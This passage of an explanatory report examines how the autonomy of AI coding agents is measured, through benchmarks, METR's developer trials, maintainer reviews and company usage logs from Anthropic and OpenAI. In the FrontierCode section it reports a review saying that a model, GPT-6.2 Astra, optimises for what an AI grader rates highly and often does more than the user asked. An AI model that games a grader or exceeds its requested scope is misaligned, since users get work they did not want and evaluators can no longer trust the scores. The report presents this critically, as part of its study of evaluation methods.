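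The notes should also include the number of attempts, whether the score is an average or the best of several, the limits on tokens, time and memory, and how much reasoning the company allowed each model. A high budget is legitimate if customers can buy the same thing, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model performs at the cheaper default setting. More spending doesn't guarantee a better result. Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold but 52.1% in another that read 65 times as many tokens.

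Missing tasks change a score little if they were left out at random. Liu and Han compared three scaffolds for Opus 5.5 on the 391 tasks that all three had completed. The tasks ran in a random order set beforehand. Claude Code passed 95.1% of those 391 tasks and 94.4% of the full 447. But if a company leaves out tasks because they caused trouble, a careful reader would count each one as a failure.

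Scores for rival models often come from their makers' announcements and were obtained with different scaffolds and budgets, so the notes should list who ran each model. The choice of rival also matters, because a newer version may be available. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its successor in February 2026.

Comparing the table with the one for the company's previous model also shows which benchmarks the company has dropped. It may have a good reason, as when Anthropic left out the nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified. Dropping a benchmark that still had room for improvement is more suspicious, because the new model may have done worse on it. Anthropic did report SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE for Claude Opus 5, even though it scored slightly lower than Fable 5 on both.

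## Whether developers would accept the work, and whether it makes them faster

A company's results table usually counts only work that passed an automatic check. A developer who uses an agent still has to read its code, decide whether it is good enough and often repair it. If that takes as long as writing the code would have, the agent has saved no work, even if its code passed the check. METR has studied this problem by timing developers with and without AI and by asking experts whether they would accept an agent's code.

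### The trial that found a slowdown

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers described 246 tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Random assignment should make the two sets of tasks about equally hard, so a consistent difference in time is probably an effect of AI.

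Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when METR allowed them to use AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that they nevertheless believed AI was speeding them up. This is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity.

The slowdown surprised METR because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. But the trial was closer to ordinary work. The developers were working on unfinished tasks, so there were no published solutions for a model to memorise, and they judged the results by their own standards instead of hidden tests. The finding is now mainly of historical interest because METR collected the data between February and June 2025, and both the models and the way developers use them have changed a great deal since then.

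### Why the follow-up broke down

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. On February 24, 2026, METR (2026) published the estimates below and warned that they were unreliable. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
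| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't prove that AI saved time. The first trial's interval and the one for returning developers overlap only between 2% and 9% slower, which suggests that AI had become more helpful to those developers. Bowley wrote to correct posts that presented the update as evidence of an 18% productivity gain. METR's progress report for those months makes a stronger claim than the full update, saying the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, although it also calls the method unreliable.

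The study design stopped working because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without it. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

A few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 22%, but if the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do slow work by hand.

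The submitted tasks had problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, examines how much the missing tasks and developers could change the estimate. It starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. It presents the 20% as a way to explore the bias, not as a best guess.

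METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would be even more likely to decline to take part.

### What a time saving says about autonomy

A simple model shows how an agent that often succeeds can still slow people down. Suppose the developer first tries the agent and, if the result isn't good enough, does the task by hand:

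**expected time with the agent = s + (1 − p) × t**

The agent saves time only if *s* is less than *p* × *t*, where *s* is the time the developer spends writing the request, waiting and checking the result, *p* is the chance that the result is good enough to use, and *t* is the time the task takes by hand. On a one-hour task with a 50% chance of success, the request, the wait and the check must take less than 30 minutes in total. If only half of the apparent successes are usable, the limit falls to 15 minutes.

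A more autonomous agent has a higher *p*, but the time saved also depends on *s*, which can change for other reasons. A faster model shortens the wait even if it can't do anything new. An agent that takes on larger jobs may produce code that takes longer to check, which can cancel out the gain. METR's trials also allowed any kind of AI help, so a developer could save time by asking a chatbot to explain an error message, even though no agent had completed anything.

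The time that matters is also changing as developers run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, but with an agent it takes 90 minutes from start to finish and only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. The agent made the task take 50% longer but cut the developer's work by two-thirds. The time spent paying attention is a much closer measure of autonomy, and developers in METR's second trial found it hard to report.

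A trial can therefore show whether a tool is useful to a particular group of people, but it can't separate how much the agent did alone from how well those people worked with it. Finding out what the agent can do alone requires examining its work before anyone repairs it.

### Eighteen issues and no mergeable code

In August 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, on 18 issues from two of the projects in its first trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR ran hidden tests that the original developers had written. Its staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 of the 18 issues to judge whether the project could merge it without substantial further work.

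The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. None of the 15 reviewed attempts was ready to merge. Each had at least three of the five kinds of defect that the reviewers looked for:

| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
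| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Outside the core function, passing attempts had about as many defects as failing ones. The hidden tests seem to have been a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work, although four passing attempts are too few to be sure. Even if half of the agent's passing work were mergeable, there would be a 6% chance that a sample of four contained no mergeable attempts.

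The 38% pass rate is close to what METR's time horizon predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour, so with a β of 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, it should pass about 44% of tasks that take a person 1.3 hours. On these projects, the time horizon therefore predicted reasonably well whether the code would pass its tests, but it was a poor guide to whether the project could use the code.

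Work that can't be merged as it stands can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix an attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work. These are rough guesses by reviewers who had not written the original code. Fixing an attempt could therefore save some time, but writing the request, waiting for the agent and finding the defects could easily use up the saving, which would help explain the slowdown in the trial.

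Both projects are large and have strict rules on documentation and formatting, so an agent might do better on a small internal tool. METR also made little effort to get the agent's best performance, and a reminder about the project's rules could have prevented some of the defects. The reviewers were not maintainers of the two projects, so they may have been stricter or more lenient than the maintainers would be.

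### What maintainers rejected

For its next study, from March 2026, METR recruited four actual maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (METR, 2026). They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. For each change, a maintainer decided whether to merge it or request revisions, and gave a reason for any rejection.

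The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% because it did not expect an agent to reach 100%, given that code review is partly a matter of taste and standards can change over the years. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

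After this adjustment, the maintainers still scored the models 24 points lower on average than the automatic tests did. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the work that passes the tests. Its unadjusted averages imply that the maintainers approved a little under 40% of the passing AI changes, compared with 68% of the human ones. The human figure is based on only 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

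Besides those with poor code quality, some changes were rejected because they broke other parts of the program, or because they failed to fix the reported problem despite passing the tests. Users can tolerate awkward style but not a fix that doesn't work, so METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable. When it counted every change that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still about half of what the tests suggested.

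The review conditions both helped and hurt the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a defect in all four passing attempts in the earlier study. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes as already merged into their projects, and they reviewed without the automatic checks they normally use.

METR doesn't think the result proves the models can't produce mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise a change after the first review, and better prompts might have prevented many of the rejections. One attempt is still a reasonable test of autonomy, because a maintainer who explains what is wrong and asks for another version is intervening in the task. Instructions that maintainers write once and give to every agent are different, because they don't require anyone's attention during the task.

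METR used the 31 changes that failed the tests to look for the opposite error, in which the tests reject good work. The maintainers found this error in only one of the 27 tasks these changes covered. With so few tasks, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found material flaws in tasks that make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

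### Whether the gap is narrowing

METR's five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the study also gives some indication of a trend. Scores from the tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers, which would mean a widening gap. The estimate changes a great deal with the choice of models and projects:

| Results included | Extra yearly rise in test scores, in points | Standard error |
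|---|---|---|
| All five models, all three projects | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led when they came out | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five models, scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| All five models, Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |

METR calls this weak evidence. A gap in points can also widen while the quality of the passing work stays the same. If maintainers always accept half of what passes, a rise in an agent's test score from 40% to 80% widens the gap from 20 points to 40. The share of passing work that maintainers would merge is a better measure of quality.

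The reasons for rejection suggest that newer models were getting closer to acceptable work. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more changes approved than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now had only code quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

Naam argues that the gap between the real world and forecasts based on benchmarks grows every month. OpenAI estimates that agents' success on its two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Both can be true, because success on real tasks can rise quickly and still fall behind a forecast that rises faster. Unlike METR's study, neither source compares how often work passes tests with how often developers would accept it on the same tasks.

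### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind Devin, has a benchmark called *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) that grades an agent's change on whether a maintainer of the project would merge it. Code that works can therefore still fail. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison. Anthropic's previous generation of models had already reached 95% on SWE-bench Verified, so FrontierCode leaves much more room for improvement.

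These two figures come from different tasks, so they do not measure the gap between passing and acceptable work. An evaluator would have to apply both standards to the same changes to measure that. Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode is not necessarily low, since the maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of changes that their own projects had merged. Fable 5.2 would be at about 72% of the human level if the best human work also scored 68% on FrontierCode, and at about half if human work scored close to 100%.

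Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which qualities a benchmark rewards. At least one competitor also uses FrontierCode 2.0. OpenAI included it in the launch charts for GPT-6.2, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which adds that the charts were somewhat selected to make the models look good.

The same review says that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, and that it often does more than the user asked. Both are problems for any attempt to automate a maintainer's judgement. A maintainer would have good reason to reject a correct repair that came with unrequested changes. If an AI grader didn't penalize those changes, the score would rise without the work becoming more acceptable. People therefore still need to check a sample of the grades, especially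 when a new model does unexpectedly well.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A maintainer decides whether to accept work on a task that somebody has already defined. In research and product development, people also have to decide which tasks are worth doing, and automated tests do little to help an agent make that choice. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could rebuild programs that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement or an understanding of adversaries.

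In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of this kind to METR's measurements. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the proposals. The researchers were well placed to judge because designing evaluations is their job. But outsiders can't check their opinions as easily as a test result, and a different organisation might want different evaluations.

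The press coverage emphasised that METR's staff considered none of the proposals useful. Newsroom America, which reported this, also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile if the bar means that a proposal is useful. Perhaps the best proposals were good enough to make the researchers hesitate, but not good enough to adopt. The higher rating indicates improvement, but it doesn't mean that METR had started using the proposals.

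Human researchers also have many ideas that come to nothing, so a borderline grade for a model would mean more alongside grades for proposals written by people. METR has a useful comparison of this kind, because its maintainers also reviewed human changes and rejected 32% of them.

In the other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, on which METR (2026) had tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), contains short texts that defend a position on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, together with 951 critiques of those texts. Experts rated how central each critique was to the position, how strong and correct it was, and how good it was overall. The idea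 is that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often still agree on whether an objection to it is any good.

One argument is meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique an overall score of 0 or close to it, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. They gave nearly full marks to another critique, that the second premise assumes the truth of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs. Claude Opus 4 accepted the first critique and rated its strength at 0.9 out of 1.

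Cooper and colleagues score a model partly by how well it ranks critiques of the same text. For each pair of critiques, the penalty is zero if the model puts them in the same order as the human rater. Otherwise, it is the difference between the two human scores, so the penalty is larger when the critiques differ more in quality. The model's error is the total penalty divided by the number of pairs. For example, if the human scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 and the model swaps the best two, it gets a penalty of 0.4 on one of three pairs, for an error of about 0.13. Random guessing would give an average error of 0.30.

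The human ratings are not an objective standard. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active rater rated 211. The experts also discussed their largest disagreements and sometimes revised their scores. If METR compared models with these experts, it set a demanding standard, because the experts knew the scoring rules well and shared an understanding of what counts as a good objection.

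A model could also score well on this dataset by recognising writing style instead of judging the argument, because critiques written by models are disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Models did worse than people despite this possible shortcut, which is fairly good evidence of a real weakness in judging arguments.

METR can track progress more easily with the philosophical arguments than with evaluation design, because the arguments already have human ratings and METR can run old and new models on them with little extra work. For evaluation design, staff need to read new proposals from every model, and their standards may change as they see better ones. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on work that is hard to verify will remain difficult to establish.

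## Records of how agents are used at work

People who use coding agents at work leave a record of what they asked for, how long the agent ran and when they stepped in. These logs cover far more work than any benchmark, including vague requests and jobs without an automatic test. Much of the work is also new, so a model can't have memorised the solution. But the users, their requests, the scaffold and the model all change from month to month, and a change in any of them could produce a better figure.

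### What a log can measure

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a login page. After four minutes the developer sees the agent editing the wrong file, stops it and explains where the fault is. The agent works for another ten minutes and finishes. The log contains two turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), one of four minutes and one of ten, as well as one interruption, one intervention and a list of the commands the developer approved.

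The log doesn't directly record whether the login page now works, so that has to be inferred from what happened next, such as whether the developer kept the code. A language model usually makes this judgment, because companies have too many sessions for people to read and Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its staff from inspecting the underlying data. Success rates are therefore less direct measurements than running times and approvals, which are simple counts.

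Interruptions are also not always interventions. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is a clear intervention. In 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue on their own.

Agents also stop on their own. Claude did so most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). On complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so counting only interruptions would leave out much of the help people gave.

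### How people supervise Claude Code

The longest turns in Claude Code, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length in the months before mid-January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests they shortened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

This figure can change with the number of users, even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose newcomers contribute half of all turns but none of the long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, so the cut-off falls. So neither the earlier rise nor the later decline is good evidence that what the agent can do has changed.

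How people supervise the agent changes more clearly with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. People who approve every command rarely need to interrupt because they can stop a mistake before it happens, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong.

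A low interruption rate can therefore mean that users are supervising the agent closely, and the rate can rise as they come to trust it more. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Default settings matter too, because Claude Code asks for approval unless users change the setting, and some may take a while to do so.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. The share may be lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, or because more experienced users set those tasks, so the gap doesn't show that agents need less help with harder work. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

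Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Part of its argument is that the longest turns last about 42 minutes, far less than METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, though it acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. People may also have good reason to supervise an agent closely if it fails half of the long tasks they could give it. Better evidence is that Anthropic's own staff intervened less while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

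A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, including time spent reading, correcting and waiting.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

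### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or 24.8 hours of running time, since an agent-workday is eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is not the number of researchers the agents could replace. Four agents that each spend eight hours failing at the same problem add four agent-workdays, while one that solves it in an hour adds an eighth of one.

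The time agents spend running has kept growing quickly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's November report, gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Infobae dates the lower figure to May and specifies that the figures are per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per working day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over 10% had run at least 16.

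At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day in October. Any improvement in success over the same period could therefore come partly from larger token budgets or more attempts.

Changes in how often researchers ask one another for help may be more revealing. OpenAI found that posts in one of its main technical support channels had declined, and that one team had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments because fewer people came. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence suggests that agents now answer questions that colleagues used to answer, and collecting it did not require anyone to judge whether an agent had succeeded. However, it covers only one kind of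 help, and a researcher may still need several exchanges with the agent to get an answer.

### How OpenAI counts successes

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify sessions. The agent grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and looked for evidence of how each turned out. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. The same classifications show that most successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the latest six months needed an intervention.

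OpenAI excluded every task with an uncertain outcome from its success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 35 succeed, 40 fail and 25 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 35 out of 75, or 47%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 60%. Tasks that lack a clear check are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, and agents tend to do worse on them, so the exclusion probably raises the reported rate. It could also distort the trend if the share of uncertain tasks changes over time.

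The November report focuses on tasks that agents complete on their own. Besides the doubling from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI estimates that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. These are among the most relevant figures any company has published, because they show how often agents complete difficult tasks without help. If half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October still needed human intervention, the total success rate on those tasks, with or without help, would have been about 70%.

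Success rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary, the Russian account and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of its headings are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
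| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Coding is near the bottom of the list. A customer who reads that agents complete nearly half of research tasks and expects the same rate in programming would be disappointed if the work resembled the last two rows.

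The classifier may also judge work successful too early. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later, in another session, the classifier could easily miss it. METR's study of maintainers found this kind of problem in work that had passed its tests, and there is no obvious reason why a classifier that reads logs would avoid it.

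### How a changing mix of tasks can imitate progress

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This can have a large effect. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve code for running models, and that neither rate ever changes:

- When monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the average success rate is 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 36%.
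- When monitoring makes up 60%, the average is 0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 25%, or about 57%.

The average would rise by 21 points, nearly as much as the gain OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks, even though the agents had not improved.

Some evidence suggests that the mix did move in this direction. OpenAI found that agents produced more text for every kind of research work in August than in January, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table. But more text doesn't necessarily mean more tasks, because a monitoring job may produce a lot of text.

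OpenAI also found that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks, which could hide progress. Suppose the agents improve to 85% on monitoring and 40% on the harder code, and researchers respond by cutting monitoring from 60% of tasks to 20%. The average falls from 57% to 49%, even though the agents have improved at both.

Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, solves only part of the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job are not equally hard for an agent. A better method is to apply each month's success rates to the same mix of tasks. For example, if the success rate rose from 60% to 79% on monitoring and from 15% to 25% on coding, the rate for an equal mix would rise from 37.5% to 52%, regardless of how many tasks of each kind the researchers had delegated.

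Judging roughly from the published rates, a change in the mix of requests probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The lowest rate in the table is 25%, but agents succeeded at only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the table's rates had applied to those tasks then, no mix could have averaged as low as 23%. This argument isn't conclusive, because the table probably includes shorter tasks, on which agents do better. Still, it would be surprising if a change in requests alone had doubled the success rate in both groups. Some of the gain is probably real, although better models, better scaffolds and higher spending could all have contributed.

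### Nine minutes, 16 minutes and the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and that agents at Google do so on tasks that take about nine minutes. Google DeepMind published the success rates behind the Google estimate when it released Gemini 4 Argon. These rates resemble OpenAI's but cover only one period, so they can't show whether agents at Google are improving.

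Naam estimates benchmark-based 80% time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are about nine hours for OpenAI's models, 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's records, and about six hours for Google's models, 41 times the estimate from Google's records. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

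The calculation below puts OpenAI's success rates into METR's formula as a rough check. It assumes tasks in the two groups take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October agrees with Naam's estimate, though partly by luck, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures before making the estimate. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the pace METR measures, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. So agents became much better at work that takes hours but only slightly more dependable on short jobs, which fits Naam's claim about slow growth.

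The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% horizons because they lie far outside the range of task lengths in the two groups. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes. The gap with benchmarks is also smaller at 50% success. A benchmark horizon of one working week is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's records.

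**Expert and newcomer speeds.** OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the company's systems. If such an expert is ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed, a 16-minute task would take a newcomer 160 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. But ten is the top of the range. If experts are only three times as fast, an 11-fold gap remains.

The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are also extrapolations. The last measured 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so the extrapolation accounts for at most about half of the ratio. It probably accounts for less, because by October OpenAI's researchers were using newer models, which may well have longer horizons than Mythos Preview.

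Ambiguous requests can make an agent's 80% horizon look much too short. Suppose 15% of the tasks in a log are impossible, too vague to complete or spoiled by a broken tool. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, the task length at which an agent succeeds 94% of the time is a fifth of the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, so the 80% horizon could look five times too short. Naam raised the OpenAI estimate to allow for such requests and for tool errors, and reports that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

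Researchers also choose what to delegate, which could bias the result in either direction. They may keep the hardest work for themselves, which makes agents look better. But trying an agent takes little effort, so they may also give it tasks they expect it to fail, to see how far it gets. Benchmark tasks aren't selected this way, but benchmark designers leave out work that a program can't score.

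Together, these differences could account for most of the gap, but only if several of them are near the top of their plausible range. Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of what a company can hand over to an agent today. The comparison is weaker evidence against METR's trend, because the 50% horizon inside OpenAI also rose quickly. For a manager who wants to know how much checking an agent needs, the records are the better guide. If a fifth of short requests fail because employees explain them badly, the manager still has to deal with those failures.

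### What researchers say about their own agents

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about how much they value the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer to a separate question was that they would give up 30% of the team's computing power. Infobae reports another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

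These answers are hypothetical, since no researcher actually had to lose a colleague. The 27 of 28 researchers who found the new model useful are probably right, but they could easily misjudge how much time it saves, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Their preference is also weak evidence of autonomy, because a researcher might value an agent highly and still correct it every ten minutes.

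The staff's accounts of where ideas came from are more direct evidence of what agents do alone. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, the first and largest stage of building the model, credited people with all of the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could make it work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

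Several researchers still complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close review. One doubted that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. These few recollections can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with the records of use, in which high-level planning accounts for very little of what agents write.

### Records that outsiders can collect

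Outsiders can't read OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs, but many coding agents leave traces on GitHub. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. That figure measures adoption; to learn about autonomy, a researcher has to follow individual pull requests and see whether maintainers merged them, how many revisions they asked for and whether anyone later undid the change.

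Even a merged pull request can involve a lot of unrecorded human work. If a developer spends three hours correcting an agent's code before submitting it, the public record contains only the corrected version. Researchers also count some agent work as human, because people submit it under their own names without marking it. In small projects, the person who ran the agent may also approve the result, which makes a high merge rate easy to achieve.

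Comparing agents' merge rates with humans' also requires care. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes too, so a merge rate well below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the work is poor. Agents may also get more of the simple jobs, such as updating documentation. As with OpenAI's averages, a rising merge rate could come from a change in which jobs agents are given.

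Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* links records of Claude Code sessions to GitHub data, so an analyst can compare how long an agent worked between human inputs with how productive the session was. This is a sensible way to check whether long runs lead to useful work, and it doesn't rely on an AI company's account of its own staff. But the dataset is proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

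A full transcript is more informative than either source because it contains every request, action and reply. Kwa and colleagues used transcripts to find that newer models repeat failed actions less often, which a success rate would not show. Analysts can also use transcripts of real work to estimate how long the same job would have taken a person, and compare that with the time the user spent.

Such estimates tend to exaggerate the time saved. If an agent takes ten minutes to produce charts that would have taken a developer five hours, the work appears to be 30 times faster. But if the charts were only mildly useful, the developer would never have spent five hours on them. The transcript also omits any time the user later spends fixing the result elsewhere.

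For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based mainly at Princeton spent more than 100 hours on the transcripts of two long agent runs. The runs were part of an experiment, not ordinary use. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

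The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. They knew agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two cases are also too few for a success rate. But the transcripts offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the authors' taste. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automatic reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Both stopped with hours left and over half of their model-use budget unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. By running time alone, each run would count as nearly six days of autonomous research.

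## Who measures, with what access and on whose terms

The companies that sell coding agents hold the most detailed records of what the agents do. Outsiders see those records only if a company agrees, and the company can attach conditions. Evaluators who use only public products avoid those conditions, but they can't test unreleased models or read internal logs.

### What independence consists of

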